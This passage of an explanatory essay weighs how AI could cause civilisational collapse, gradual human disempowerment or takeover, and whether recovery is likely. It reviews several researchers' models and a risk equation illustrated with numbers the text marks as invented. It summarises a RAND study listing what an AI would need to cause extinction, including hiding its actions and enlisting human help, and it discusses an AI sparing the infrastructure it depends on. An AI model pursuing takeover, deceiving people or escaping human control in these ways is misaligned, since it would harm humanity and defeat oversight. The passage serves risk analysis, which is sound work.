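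Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. This interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of these processes but doesn't provide any, so permanent collapse is an assumption of the scenario, just as recovery is an assumption of the dynamic inoperability model.

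Bales develops a related idea, a "polycrisis" in which several harms from AI make one another worse. The argument starts from a fairly moderate future, in which no single group dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Society's ability to respond to problems could still decline in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens governments.
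- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British health services with little spare capacity.
- Wealthy people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Exhaustion can set in suddenly once attacks arrive faster than responders can deal with them. Suppose an agency can deal with ten cyberattacks a month. It keeps up if there are nine, but if the number rises by a third to twelve, it has 24 unresolved cases after a year and 48 after two.

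Bales describes three main routes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe: an extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of control to AI systems, and an AI takeover that a weakened society fails to stop. Electricity and industry could keep working in all three. Bales deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate.

### When output recovers but human control does not

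Kulveit and colleagues examine the gradual transfer of control in most detail. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, people would lose much of their leverage. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages, for example, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

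Losses of influence could also reinforce one another, even if no AI seeks power. Voters might ask the government to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP today. The later figures in this table are invented:

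| | Total output | Share that people's spending directs | Amount that people's spending directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

Output is ten times as high in both later cases. In the last row, people have less than half as much to spend as today, and their purchasing power might be even lower if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

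An input-output model can't detect the change. In the two-sector economy, final users buy 50 units of electricity and 50 of fuel. If households bought only 5 of each and companies building data centres bought the other 45, both sectors would still produce 100 units and their inoperability would be zero. The model would also show a full recovery if this pattern of spending emerged after a disaster.

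In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also resist, organise, interpret events differently and come into conflict, so a trend towards disempowerment could stall or reverse. Jedlička expects that some of the greatest disruption could come from people anticipating advanced AI rather than from the AI itself.

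This is a strong objection to a smooth decline. Resistance is more likely to work early, though, while strikes and elections still matter. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make both less effective over time. Resistance could also lead to a war that damaged infrastructure, replacing a gradual loss of control with an acute catastrophe.

### Adding up the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki account for both possibilities in one equation:

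```
existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)
```

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part. *Q* is the chance that, after such a disaster, humanity avoids all three of extinction, permanent loss of civilisation's capacity, and permanent loss of human control, which includes gradual disempowerment.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, that *Q* is 95%, and that the risk without a catastrophe is 2%. The total is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.02, or 2.5%. Changing one number at a time gives:

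| Change | Risk through catastrophe | Risk without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe half as likely | 0.25% | 2% | 2.25% |
| *Q* rises to 99% | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| *Q* falls to 50% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Risk without catastrophe halves | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

With these numbers, four fifths of the risk would remain even if recovery from every catastrophe were certain. If the risk without a catastrophe were only 0.1%, most of the risk would come from failing to recover. The equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to determine which case is closer to reality.

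Models of production could help estimate the chance of keeping or restoring civilisation's capacity, which is only part of *Q*. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss of capacity and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss of control. *Q* could then be anywhere from 84% to 90%, depending on how far the bad outcomes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply multiplying the three chances, because the outcomes may share causes.

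*Q* can also fall when the world gets safer. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a mild catastrophe with a 95% chance of recovery, and a 1% chance of a severe one with a 50% chance of recovery. The existential risk from the two is 0.7%, and *Q* is 86%. If better security cuts the chance of the mild catastrophe to 1%, the existential risk falls to 0.55%, but *Q* falls to 72.5%, because a catastrophe that does happen is more likely to be severe.

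Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually don't separate collapse from existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports figures from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher). Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses. Some people use "p(doom)" for extinction only, while others include collapse or loss of control, so two people giving the same number may disagree about whether civilisation would recover.

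### Could an AI outlast the society it destroyed?

Researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill everyone, then looked for ways to prove themselves wrong. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

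The team concluded that even a war using all of the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. It considered extinction through engineered diseases or extreme warming possible but immensely difficult to bring about, and thought that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
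- the ability to get people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human support

The last requirement matters because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI with lasting control over humanity would not need speed or advanced technology to cause extinction. That may be true, but humanity would already have lost control by then, and a permanent loss of control is itself an existential catastrophe. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. RAND's finding is good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause, but the team deliberately excluded collapses that left survivors, so the finding provides little reassurance about recovery or control.

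Today's kind of AI would struggle to keep running without people, because it needs electricity and computer chips. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, about a third would be left after five years and a tenth after ten. An AI that brought down the world's grids would also cut off its own power, which limits how long its attack could last.

This limit does not rule out a collapse. An AI could cause one by mistake, or people could use AI to attack a grid without caring what happened to the AI. The damage could outlast the attack. An AI might also spare the power stations and chip factories it needed, in which case some industry would survive but people might not control it.

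Such an economy might not even need to feed people. In the earlier example, production used up 80% of output, and a quarter of that went to keeping workers alive. If robots did all the work and needed nothing beyond the inputs and replacement equipment already counted, production would use up only 60%. But real robots would need more energy and parts than that, and nobody has yet built an economy that can maintain itself without human workers.

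AI could also help people recover. Bales acknowledges that it might strengthen cyber defence and make governments more capable. After an attack on software, AI could help engineers find and fix the flaw. After a blackout, a model stored on a local computer could help a mechanic diagnose a broken generator, as long as the computer had power.

AI could do much less about a shortage of power transformers, because better instructions can't replace a missing factory. If the collapse had started with a fault in a widely used model, engineers would also need a different model, or people who could do the work without one.
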